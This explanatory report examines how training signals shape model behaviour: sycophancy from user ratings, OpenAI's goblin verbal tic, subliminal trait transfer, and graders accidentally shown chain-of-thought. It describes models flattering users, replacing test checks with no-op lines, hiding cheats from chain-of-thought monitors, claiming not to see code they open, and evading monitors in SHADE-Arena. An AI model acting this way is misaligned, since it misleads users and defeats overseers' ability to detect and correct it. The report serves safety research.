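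*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives theoretical support for blaming the ratings. It analyses an idealised case with unlimited comparison data and perfect optimisation, and attributes sycophancy to people's preferences rather than to errors in the reward model. If that is right, more ratings would not help, just as more labels would not have stopped the copying in 2019.

Evidence from open models complicates this account. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three sycophancy benchmarks on checkpoints of three open models. After supervised fine-tuning, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. In one model, Olmo 3, agreement with users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5% in the stage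 after preference training, which used rewards that a program can verify.

Some of this disagreement may come from the measurements. A common test counts how often a model changes its answer after a user objects. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) points out that this count depends on both how strongly the objection moves the model and how firmly the model initially held its answer. Post-training changes that initial firmness far more than it changes the effect of the objection.

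Yang and colleagues' findings suggest that GPT-4o may already have been quite sycophantic before anyone added thumbs data, which would fit GG's behaviour. The findings are less informative about the jump from GG to HH, because the models they studied have 3 to 8 billion parameters, learned from curated preference datasets, and received no new reward based on ratings from a live product.

### The case for and against user ratings

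OpenAI still defends using such feedback. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, and prepared tests can't anticipate every problem that hundreds of millions of people will run into. OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong makes a similar case for tracking return visits, which she says show that ChatGPT "is useful enough to come back to". Users also exposed the April fault, largely through public complaints, which, unlike rating totals, can describe a problem.

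Cheng and colleagues argue that turning approval into a goal creates "perverse incentives", because the same feature that causes harm also increases engagement. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training chatbots to keep people coming back was risky, and that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

These positions are partly compatible. Developers can use a thumbs-down as a prompt to read a conversation and find a fault without including the rating in the reward. The evidence against using thumbs-up as a reward is stronger, at least for personal advice, where people can like an answer because it wrongly sides with them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* discusses another option: keep learning from preferences but subtract a penalty whenever a detector finds unwarranted agreement, though this depends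 on the detector's accuracy.

### What OpenAI changed, and later models

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results looked good. It promised to give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some models early, and explain the known limitations of smaller updates. It also planned to base feedback more heavily on long-term satisfaction. The *Science* experiments suggest that measuring this satisfaction by return visits would still reward flattery.

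Some of the changes were visible by October 2025, when OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* included a new evaluation of emotional reliance for an update to ChatGPT's default model. Emotional reliance was one of the topics missing from the April checks.

For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that on prepared conversations, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy and GPT-5's fast model scored 0.052. In early tests with real users, sycophantic replies were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. OpenAI does not say whether it used the same grader for the reward and these measurements. If it did, the measurements share the weakness of the April A/B test. *GPT-5s are alive*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, accepts that subtler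 flattery is a large improvement for now, but warns that training against obvious flattery may teach models to flatter without people noticing.

Outside tests also found improvement, though problems remained. A study from the City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 safer than GPT-4o, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI pourrait enfin corriger le plus gros problème de ChatGPT*. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit comparing ChatGPT-5 with ChatGPT-4o in 20-turn conversations, found substantial negative behaviour even in updated models. When the auditors tested the same developer interface two months apart, the behaviour had completely reversed, so a result for a named model may soon be out of date.

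A Stanford team tested 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026 for 50 behaviours described in earlier papers, using the original prompts. Nearly half of the behaviours had practically disappeared, but sycophancy was one of three that had grown stronger, as Gubailovsky (2026) reported in the Russian magazine *TechInsider*.

Longer conversations reveal more sycophancy. In *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user defended a false belief for up to 25 turns. GPT-5.6 Terra had endorsed the belief in 25% of conversations by the fifth turn and in 65% by the last. In models whose reasoning the team could read, that reasoning often still contained the correct position when the model gave in. Thumbs ratings are poorly suited to detecting models that give in gradually, because users rate one reply at a time.

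Reducing sycophancy can also make a model cold. Users complained that GPT-5 felt colder than its predecessor, and in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, measured both failures in ten-turn conversations. With an ordinary system prompt, eight current models gave sycophantic answers in 26% to 64% of the scenarios designed to provoke them. An instruction to prioritise accuracy cut GPT-6-Astra's rate from 27.4% to 3.1%, but its failures to respond properly to people's feelings rose from 0.9% to 15.5%. A prompt that also asked for proportionate warmth reduced sycophancy to 8.2% without that increase in the other failure, though the team had tuned the prompt against its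 own scoring rules. The team asks developers not to train on the benchmark's scores, because a model would then learn to satisfy the benchmark's judge.

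## A reward for one personality that spread to other models: OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI added thumbs ratings to GPT-4o's training to improve its answers for everyone. A year later, the company described a reward that it intended for only one of ChatGPT's optional personalities but that seems to have changed how its models wrote in general. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that, starting with GPT-5.1, the models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors.

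The habit was mostly harmless but unusually easy to trace. A simple text search can count mentions of goblins in user conversations, training rollouts and stored datasets, whereas detecting flattery takes a judge.

### Two investigations

In November 2025, users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a verbal tic as an expression that keeps recurring with little need for it in context. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include both in the check. Since the launch of GPT-5.1, "goblin" had become 175% more frequent in ChatGPT and "gremlin" 52%. OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming at the time.

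The increase was larger with GPT-5.4. A user called pants2, in *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, reported seeing the word in almost every conversation, including the warning "this stuff turns into legal goblins fast". OpenAI investigated again and found that the mentions clustered in one personality, "Nerdy". A personality in ChatGPT is a system prompt that users can select, and this one asked for a playful mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Per response, mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent as in the rest of ChatGPT:

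$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx 78.$$

PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* gives the changes from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 shown in OpenAI's chart:

| Personality | Change in goblin mentions |
|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% |
| Quirky | +737% |
| Friendly | +265% |
| Default | +64% |
| Efficient, Professional | Fell |

A playful system prompt can be expected to produce some mentions of creatures, but the mentions kept rising from one release to the next, so OpenAI suspected that something in the personality training was amplifying them.

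### Comparing rewards within a task

The team used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to go through outputs that models had written during RL. For each task, it compared outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs that contained neither. OpenAI hasn't published its exact formula, but the simplest version calculates, for each task $t$ and each reward signal,

$$u_t = \text{mean reward with the word} - \text{mean reward without it},$$

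and then averages $u_t$ over a dataset. A positive result, or uplift, means that the signal tended to score creature outputs higher.

The comparison has to stay within a task because some tasks attract both goblins and high scores. In this invented example, the reward is completely indifferent to goblins:

| Task | Outputs with "goblin" | Outputs without |
|---|---|---|
| Explain entropy playfully | 8, averaging 0.8 | 2, averaging 0.8 |
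| Explain a tax form | 2, averaging 0.3 | 8, averaging 0.3 |
| Both tasks pooled | 10, averaging 0.7 | 10, averaging 0.4 |

Pooling the tasks makes goblins appear to add 0.3 points, although they add nothing within each task. A method like GRPO also compares answers within a task, so it reinforces goblins when an answer containing them outscores other answers to the same question, but not when every answer to the entropy question scores high.

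The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out immediately, with a positive uplift in 76.2% of the audited datasets. If there were no real connection, roughly half the datasets would show a positive uplift by chance. The smallest number of datasets that could give 76.2% is 21, with 16 positive. The probability of getting 16 or more by chance is about 1.3% if the datasets are independent, and a 76.2% result would be even less likely with more datasets. But OpenAI picked this signal out of several, which makes a chance finding somewhat more plausible. The percentage also doesn't measure how large the uplift was.

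Even within a task, the outputs with goblins may differ in other ways. They may be more playful throughout, which the reward was supposed to encourage, or they may be longer. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes reward models that give longer answers higher scores regardless of quality. A stricter audit would take one answer, replace "goblin" with "nuisance", and score both versions. If the score drops, the grader rewards the word itself. If it doesn't, the word just tends to appear in a style that the grader rewards, and a policy that stops using it may develop another verbal tic in its place.

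### Why the habit appeared without the prompt

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. To find out whether the habit was spreading, the team measured how often the model mentioned goblins during training, with and without that prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same relative proportion in both cases.

A reward can have this effect because one set of weights produces the answers to every prompt. As a simplified model, let $p_c$ be the probability that an answer mentions a goblin under system prompt $c$, and write

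$$\log\frac{p_c}{1-p_c} = a_c + s,$$

where $a_c$ belongs to that prompt and $s$ is common to all of them. If training raises only $a_{\text{Nerdy}}$, the goblins stay in Nerdy conversations. If it raises $s$ by 0.69, the odds double under every prompt. A rate of 4% becomes 7.7%, and a rate of 0.05% becomes 0.1%. Equal relative growth is thus what a change to the shared part would produce, though the same relative growth adds far fewer goblins where they were rare to begin with.

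The figures from ChatGPT's users don't fit this pattern as well. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, mentions grew about 40-fold in Nerdy but only 1.6-fold in Default, and they fell in two personalities. Under the simplified model, most of Nerdy's growth in these figures was specific to Nerdy. Training samples and user conversations contain different questions, which may explain the difference, but OpenAI doesn't reconcile the two measurements.

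Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied this kind of spread in two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. They fine-tuned the models on answers that always contained "goblin", using a different system prompt for each run, and then counted how often the models mentioned goblins under the other prompts. When they trained Llama with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", it mentioned goblins in 60.1% of answers under that prompt and 50.5% under others, a gap of only 9.6 percentage points. With "Playful Mentor", a prompt based on the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the gap was 61.9 points, so the habit was mostly limited to the prompt used in training.

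Their explanation is that a model has a default persona that influences its answers under every prompt. A habit should spread more widely if the prompt it was trained under is closer to that default. They measured closeness before fine-tuning by comparing the model's internal activations with and without the prompt. Across four habits and 15 prompts, habits tended to spread less when the training prompt was farther from the default, with average correlations of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

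By itself, the Playful Mentor result suggests that OpenAI's goblins should have stayed largely in Nerdy, but earlier training can make a behavior less confined to its prompt. When Zhao and colleagues first taught a model to mention goblins without a system prompt, and then taught it sycophancy under a personality prompt, the average gap for sycophancy fell from 20.7 points to 7.4. OpenAI's models also go through many stages of training, and OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward through RL, whereas these experiments used SFT. In a separate RL experiment by the same team, a model learned to cheat on programming tasks under a "programmer" prompt. It cheated in 49.8% of its answers under that prompt and in 53.6% under one that explicitly forbade cheating.

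The team could limit the spread by penalising changes to the model's answers when it had no system prompt:

$$\text{loss} = \text{loss}_{\text{task}} + \mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right].$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the model before fine-tuning, and the task loss still uses the training prompt. Unlike the usual KL penalty, this one applies only where the developers want no change. For Qwen with the helpful-assistant prompt, goblin mentions under other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.5%, while mentions under the training prompt rose from 56.0% to 61.0%.

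### From rollouts to the next model's training data

OpenAI describes a feedback loop as a second way for the habit to spread. Training rewards a playful style, and some of the playful rollouts contain "goblin". Because the update raises the probability of the whole rewarded answer, the word becomes more likely too, and later rollouts contain it more often. OpenAI uses some of those rollouts as examples for SFT. The model that learns from them becomes more inclined to write "goblin", and its own rollouts can become examples for the next round.

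Moving from RL to SFT removes a safeguard. In RL, a goblin answer gains only if it beats the other answers to the same task, and another reward could still push it down. SFT has no advantage term. Its loss for an example answer $y$ is

$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. The loss falls as the model gives more probability to each token of the answer, so the model learns to reproduce "goblin" along with the tokens that made the answer correct.

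Selecting the best rollouts can make the tic even more common. Suppose 2% of rollouts mention goblins, and a grader that slightly favors them keeps 60% of those and 50% of the rest. Goblins then appear in 1.2 / (1.2 + 49), or about 2.4%, of the kept examples. Such small increases can add up if each model generates data for the next. If the stored examples leave out the Nerdy prompt, the model learns to mention goblins in ordinary conversation, much as the shortened prompt in the median example no longer showed why answer B had won. OpenAI doesn't say whether it kept the prompts.

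Preference data is another possible route. If answers with goblins win comparisons, a reward model trained on those comparisons may favour creatures under any prompt.

### Why GPT-5.5 inherited the goblins

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4's goblin mentions dropped. The drop doesn't show that the model changed. If Nerdy's users had switched to other personalities and seen goblins at the usual rate for those personalities, total mentions would have fallen by about 66% with the same weights.

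GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did without Nerdy. Its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause. Staff searched GPT-5.5's SFT data and found many examples containing the two words. They later identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as other tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. Removing a system prompt from the product had not changed these examples. GPT-5.5 may also have trained with the Nerdy reward still in place, and OpenAI doesn't separate the effect of that reward from the effect of the data.

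For later training, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered out data containing creature words. Either change alone would have been incomplete, because a model could still learn the habit from old examples without the reward, and the reward could bring it back even if the data were clean.

These repairs came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures", unless they are clearly relevant. Wired reported on the instruction the day before OpenAI published its explanation, according to Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026). The instruction doesn't change the model's weights and works only where the software includes it. LMArena, which served GPT-5.5 without the instruction, posted a chart of creature words in successive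 GPT models, as *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* recounts. OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction from Codex for users who want the goblins back. PC Gamer called the instruction a band-aid, which is fair for GPT-5.5 but overlooks the two repairs to later training.

### Whether filtering the words is enough

Filtering out creature words can remove the most direct examples of the habit, but research on *subliminal learning* suggests that the remaining data may still pass some of it on. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the original experiments by Cloud and colleagues (2025), in which a "teacher" model instructed to be obsessed with cats continued number sequences. A "student" model fine-tuned on those numbers sometimes became fond of cats too, answering a question about its favourite animal with "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

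*You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) found the same effect in ordinary prose. A teacher model told to love a particular animal paraphrased texts without changing their meaning. Training on the paraphrases raised the student's preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points, even when the text expressed dislike of it, so a person checking such data for content would find nothing to remove.

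*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traces the effect to a single direction in the teacher's internal activations. When the researchers removed that direction while the teacher was generating data, the student picked up almost none of the trait. When they added it to a model with no instruction about the trait, that model's data still passed the trait on. A prompt or a reward can therefore shift a model in a way that leaves faint statistical traces across all its output.

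Filtering can also add information about a trait to the training data. In one set of tests in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), a filter removed between 39% and 84% of a biased teacher's outputs but almost none of the unbiased teachers' outputs. The biased teacher's remaining examples covered only some of the original prompts, and which prompts remained could carry information about the trait. This selection can't fully explain the transfer, because larger models passed on the trait even when the filter kept most of the data.

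The effect has limits. The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. The original work found that traits mostly failed to pass between different model families, although *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) cites later experiments in which they did, despite filtering and paraphrasing. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) cites a finding that inherited traits can disappear when the system prompt at evaluation differs from the one used in training.

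GPT-5.5's training data contained the word "goblin", which can explain its goblins without a hidden channel such as subliminal learning. Subliminal learning matters more for models trained after the filter, especially if they learn from outputs of closely related models. Counting only goblins in those models might also miss part of the effect. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students can acquire traits related to the teacher's as well as the same one. A teacher's goblins could in principle become a student's trolls, but the trolls in OpenAI's data may equally have come from a grader that rewarded creatures in general.

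A check on the whole dataset can find a pattern that no single example reveals. In *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, Jürß and Liò (2026) converted the answers in a filtered dataset into numerical summaries of their meaning, subtracted the summaries of clean reference answers, and compared the remainder with a list of possible topics. Their method scored 0.83 at identifying the hidden topic (1 is perfect, 0 is chance) when they knew which teacher model had written the data, but 0.46 when they didn't. Recording which model generated each example would therefore make later audits more reliable.

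### How well the evidence supports OpenAI's account

OpenAI's evidence about the cause of its models' verbal tic is stronger than outsiders can usually get. Juzek and Ward studied why models overuse words like "delve". *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) reports that their results were consistent with a role for human-feedback training but did not settle the cause. OpenAI could inspect the rewards directly, and it found one that favoured the goblin words in the same personality where those words were concentrated. Together with the contaminated SFT data, this is convincing evidence that training amplified the goblins.

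The reward doesn't explain where the goblins first came from. Ace Linguist's *The Gremlins and Goblins in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a search of old chats that found "gremlin" in November 2024 and "goblin" in March 2025, months before GPT-5.1. The blogger suspects the words came from slang on Tumblr and Reddit, where people call themselves goblins, and noticed that a casual tone tends to bring them out. OpenAI accepts that the habit may have started earlier but argues that a broad internet trend would have spread more evenly across ChatGPT. The uneven spread is evidence against a uniform trend, but it is compatible with slang that a playful prompt draws out and a reward then reinforces. RL can reward goblins only if some already appear in the rollouts.

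Other differences between releases could have contributed. The Quirky and Friendly personalities had large increases too, perhaps from their own prompts or rewards. Models may have become better at following playful instructions, and people who choose Nerdy may ask different questions from other users. OpenAI doesn't say whether people or another model supplied the Nerdy scores, so it's unclear whether the preference for creatures began with human raters.

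The published figures are mostly relative. A 175% rise could take a word from one answer in a million to fewer than three, or from one in a hundred to nearly three. OpenAI doesn't give the underlying rates, which would help outsiders design their own tests. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* put short questions to five GPT models, usually ten times each, and found few goblins. Asked for a creature starting with G, GPT-5.5 never answered "goblin" in the main test. The writer took this as evidence against a training artefact, but conceded the point after OpenAI published its post. One-word answers leave no room for metaphors, where the habit appeared.

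The most useful missing evidence is a rerun of the training without the Nerdy reward. Four runs, perhaps on a smaller model, would show more if they covered every combination of using or omitting the reward and reusing or not reusing rollouts for SFT. If goblins spread beyond the Nerdy prompt even when no rollouts are reused, the shared weights are enough to explain the spread. If they spread only when rollouts are reused, the data pipeline is the main cause. If they increase without the reward, OpenAI's account is incomplete. A later model free of goblins couldn't show which explanation is right, because OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data for the same models.

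## Graders that were accidentally shown the model's reasoning, 2025–2026

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called the *chain of thought* (CoT), before they answer. Researchers read it, or have another model read it, to find out why a model did something. Anthropic and OpenAI both try to keep the CoT from graders in RL, because a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may stop writing down its actual reasons. In 2026 both companies disclosed that some of their graders had received it.

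Damage to a model's reasoning is harder to measure than the goblins were to count, because training may have altered the text that would reveal a hidden motive.

### The experiment behind the rule

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes a reasoning model that OpenAI was training to complete code repositories so that all the tests passed. Sometimes the model made the tests pass without doing the work, and its reasoning often revealed this in phrases such as "Let's hack". OpenAI monitored the model with GPT-4o, which caught far more of the cheating when it could read the reasoning as well as the actions. The full paper, *CoT Monitoring*, adds that the monitored model was OpenAI's most advanced at the time, so a weaker model could usefully monitor a stronger one.

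The team then lowered the reward whenever the monitor flagged the reasoning. The penalised model cheated less than an unpenalised one and solved more tasks honestly, but it learned to cheat, and the monitor missed almost all of the cheating that remained. In one rollout, the model discusses possible causes of a bug in its reasoning, then replaces a test's check with a line that does nothing. Such hiding was possible because the monitor in this experiment read only the reasoning. A monitor that also saw the edited test could have flagged it.

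OpenAI recommended against strong training pressure on the chain of thought and urged extreme caution even with light pressure, because developers can't easily tell when a model starts hiding its reasoning.

The advantage formula for GRPO shows how a grader can teach this. Take four rollouts that pass the tests with the same cheat, two of which admit it in their reasoning:

| Grader | Rewards (two admit, two don't) | Advantages |
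|---|---|---|
| Sees only the result | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Deducts 0.2 for an admission | 0.8, 0.8, 1, 1 | −1, −1, +1, +1 |
| Deducts 0.01 for an admission | 0.99, 0.99, 1, 1 | −1, −1, +1, +1 |

All four rollouts cheat, so the update can only discourage admitting to it. As with the café answers, a deduction of 0.01 has the same effect as one of 0.2 if the rollouts' scores are otherwise equal. OpenAI and Anthropic may use other formulas, in which a small deduction would have a small effect.

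### Grading only the answer can change the reasoning too

Hiding the reasoning from graders doesn't fully protect it. *[Research Note] Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes RL experiments with a small open model, Qwen3-4B. In one puzzle, the model had to work out whether an object would set off a detector. The researchers penalised the word "detector" in the final answer but not in the reasoning. The word still became rarer in the reasoning, and in some runs it disappeared.

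A second task had no honest solution, because the researchers had added a random number to the correct answer. To pass, the model had to read the expected answer in the checking program or alter the program. A judge saw only the model's short explanations of its commands and penalised mentions of reading the program. The model kept reading the program, but its reasoning mentioned this less and less during training. In most rollouts, its explanations claimed it couldn't see code that it was opening in the same turn.

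The researchers call this *feedback spillover* and suggest two causes. One is that the same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, much as shared weights could have spread the goblins beyond the Nerdy prompt. The other is that each answer follows from the reasoning before it. A word that appears in the reasoning is more likely to appear again in the answer, so clean reasoning tends to earn more. In simplified form, the policy-gradient update is

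$$\Delta\theta \propto (r_{\text{task}} + r_{\text{penalty}})\,(g_{\text{reasoning}} + g_{\text{answer}}),$$

where each $g$ is the direction that makes that part of the text more likely. The penalty multiplies $g_{\text{reasoning}}$ even though the judge never read the reasoning. One of the researchers proposed removing that product:

$$\Delta\theta \propto r_{\text{task}}\,g_{\text{reasoning}} + (r_{\text{task}} + r_{\text{penalty}})\,g_{\text{answer}}.$$

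This addresses only the second cause. To address the first, the team tried having one model reason and another answer, which kept "detector" in the reasoning in some runs but not others.

These are toy tasks, and the cheat needs little or no reasoning, so the model loses little by leaving it out. Hiding also lowered the pass rate, from 93.8% without the judge's penalty to 82.6% with it, although a run four times as long reached 87% with even fewer admissions. Commenters on the note expect less spillover in larger models, which distinguish more clearly between reasoning and answer. In these experiments the model mostly just left things out. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) accepts both proposed causes but leaves open whether such indirect pressure could produce *encoded reasoning*, in which ordinary-looking text carries information that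 people can't see.

Reasoning can become less informative even when no monitor affects the reward. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) reports sharp drops in a monitor's accuracy in two mathematical environments where the policy earned reward only for the task. Adding a reward for satisfying the monitor made these drops worse and also lowered the monitor's accuracy in a third environment of programming problems. An added reward for reasoning that reveals more about the output, however, kept the reasoning monitorable and prevented cheating. Deliberately grading the reasoning may therefore be useful if the grader rewards openness, which an ordinary grader that receives the reasoning by accident is not designed to do.

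### Anthropic's two errors

In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to its report on Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that it had continued to avoid training on the model's chain of thought. Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed that a technical error had let the reasoning affect the reward in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes. In all of these episodes, a simulated user asked for a long report on a topic related to misuse. A disproportionate share of them came late in training.

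In April 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview disclosed a much larger error, in which reward code could see the chain of thought in about 8% of RL episodes. The error was confined to graphical computer use, office tasks, and a small set of STEM environments. It had also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, for which Anthropic gives no separate percentages. The system card for Opus 4.6 had thus reported only the smaller of two errors. The larger one also affected 7.8% of episodes in the training of a later model, Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 discussed the subject again, and the blogger thezvi used the heading "Exposing the Chain of Thought Reasoning To Grading Pressure Quite a Lot" for that part of a commentary titled *Anthropic Risk Report*.

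These are failures of delivery, in the sense used earlier, because the software showed graders more than Anthropic had decided they should see. Claude Opus 4 is a less clear case. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, notes that this older model's reasoning also reached its graders, apparently because Anthropic had not settled whether to prevent it.

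Showing a grader the model's reasoning matters only if it affects the grade. A commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of the post, *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, argued that the reasoning was irrelevant in the affected areas because only task completion counts there. Someone replied that a reward model would mark down a stated intention to cheat even if its instructions mention only task completion. The first argument is right for a script that checks one cell of a spreadsheet, while the second is right for a model that reads the whole transcript and may respond to the reasoning. Anthropic confirms that preference models were among the graders shown the reasoning in some cases, but doesn't give their share of the 8%.

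Anthropic says it is "uncertain about the extent to which this issue has affected the reasoning behavior" of Mythos Preview. It considers it plausible that the issue had some effect on the model's ability to solve problems without showing its reasoning and to keep secrets.

Its test results are compatible with such an effect. SHADE-Arena gives a model an ordinary task and a harmful side task, and tells it to complete both without alerting a monitor. Opus 4.5 mentioned the side task in its reasoning 74% of the time, compared with 26% for Opus 4.6. About 3.8% of Mythos Preview's attempts with long chains of thought succeeded undetected, compared with roughly none for earlier models.

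But greater general ability could produce the same trend, and so could inheritance. Anthropic starts each model's training with SFT on reasoning from earlier Claude models, and some of those models' ancestors had incentives to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. The system card for Opus 4.6 suggested that this inheritance might explain the missing references to side tasks. It also mentioned that the model sometimes writes text resembling its reasoning in its answers, where ordinary graders can see it, which would allow spillover. The card offered these explanations without mentioning the larger error.

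A different test gave more reassuring results. Anthropic took 11,000 maths transcripts from a late checkpoint of Opus 4.6 and fine-tuned the base model on them, once with the original reasoning and once with paraphrases. Paraphrasing would have removed most of any code hidden in word choice or punctuation, yet the two fine-tuned models performed about equally well on competition maths. A similar test on Mythos Preview had the same result. This is good evidence against encoded reasoning in maths, but the test can't detect a motive that the model never wrote down.

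Redwood Research expects the main risk to be that models leave reasoning out of their chain of thought. It thinks training against the chain of thought mostly makes a model less inclined to write down what it can work out without writing, and does little to help it solve hard problems silently. Redwood also guesses that Claude models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models, but it doesn't think these accidents are the main cause. It puts more weight on spillover from training on Claude's answers, because Claude doesn't separate its reasoning from its answers very strictly.

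Anthropic's safety case for Mythos Preview doesn't depend heavily on the reasoning being complete. The company has little confidence that any leading model gives a complete and accurate account of how it reasons. Redwood acknowledges this but still calls the errors evidence of inadequate processes. A company that can break its own rule across several models without noticing could also accidentally train on something its safety tests do rely on.

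### OpenAI's disclosure

In the same post, Redwood praised OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" in keeping such pressure off its models' reasoning. Later in 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made the same kind of mistake. It had built a system to detect training on the chain of thought, and when it ran the system on past training, it found graders that had read the reasoning. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the rollouts.

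OpenAI argued that the mistake probably had no substantial effect, and it shared a draft of its analysis with Redwood Research. Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes two main pieces of evidence. First, seeing the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the graders' scores. Second, a *monitorability score*, which measures how well a monitor can judge a model's behaviour from its reasoning, stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also reran the training of another affected model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no effect on that score, but it did not rerun the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

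Redwood accepts that this rules out a large effect on the graders, which would have been plausible beforehand. Both measurements could have missed a weak effect. OpenAI compared graders that saw the reasoning with graders that didn't, and found that they agreed about as often as two graders that both lacked the reasoning but had slightly different prompts. Redwood thinks such a pair could easily disagree 3% of the time. If so, the comparison can't rule out that the reasoning changes a grader's verdict in 1% of cases.

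Redwood gives an example of how such a grader could do harm. Suppose the model mentions a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected rollouts, and the grader lowers the reward only in those. The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same. The monitorability score wouldn't change, because it doesn't test for this omission.

The number of such rollouts could still be large. Redwood guesses that the whole RL run might have contained ten trillion tokens. If the affected grader scored 1.5% of them and responded to the reasoning in 1% of those cases, the pressure would apply to

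$$10^{13} \times 0.015 \times 0.01 = 1.5 \text{ billion tokens}.$$

Redwood suspects that this is more RL than almost any published study of damaged reasoning has used, and on a more capable model. The example with 0.1% gives 150 million tokens. (The review puts the share of rollouts in this example at 0.015% of the run, but 1.5% of 0.1% is 0.0015%, so the argument is ten times weaker for the example than for the 1% case.)

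To compare weak pressure with strong pressure, Redwood assumes that their effects scale linearly. If $\sigma_c$ is the standard deviation of the part of the reward that depends on the reasoning, and $\sigma_r$ that of the whole reward, then training on $N$ rollouts changes the reasoning about as much as training on

$$N_{\text{eff}} = N\,\frac{\sigma_c}{\sigma_r}$$

rollouts in which the reward depends on nothing else. With a ratio of 1 to 10,000, a billion affected rollouts would act like 100,000 fully graded ones. This is an approximation for simple policy gradients with small steps, and Redwood knows of no strong evidence against it. A slight but consistent deduction is a systematic error, so it adds up over a long run. OpenAI could narrow the uncertainty by publishing $\sigma_c/\sigma_r$, or the average difference between graders with and without the reasoning as a fraction of $\sigma_r$,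 which Redwood requested.

OpenAI ran experiments on how much pressure it takes to change a model's reasoning, deliberately grading properties such as how confident the reasoning sounds. All but one of the experiments applied this pressure to more samples than had been affected in any released model, and they produced no substantial change. Redwood finds this compelling for the properties OpenAI tested. It isn't clear that the result also applies to rare admissions of a bad motive, which may respond to training at a different speed.

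Redwood largely accepted OpenAI's conclusion. Its reviewer judged that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern about deploying the models that news of the accidental grading would have caused on its own, and put the chance that the training had suppressed mentions of power-seeking or similar goals at about 3%. Even then, a model's reasoning would probably still reveal a harmful action while the model was carrying it out, but it would no longer provide earlier evidence that something was wrong. Later models trained on that model's outputs could also learn to leave out such goals. The reviewer thought that ordinary spillover and SFT on older models' outputs might well matter more than such a small amount of accidental grading.

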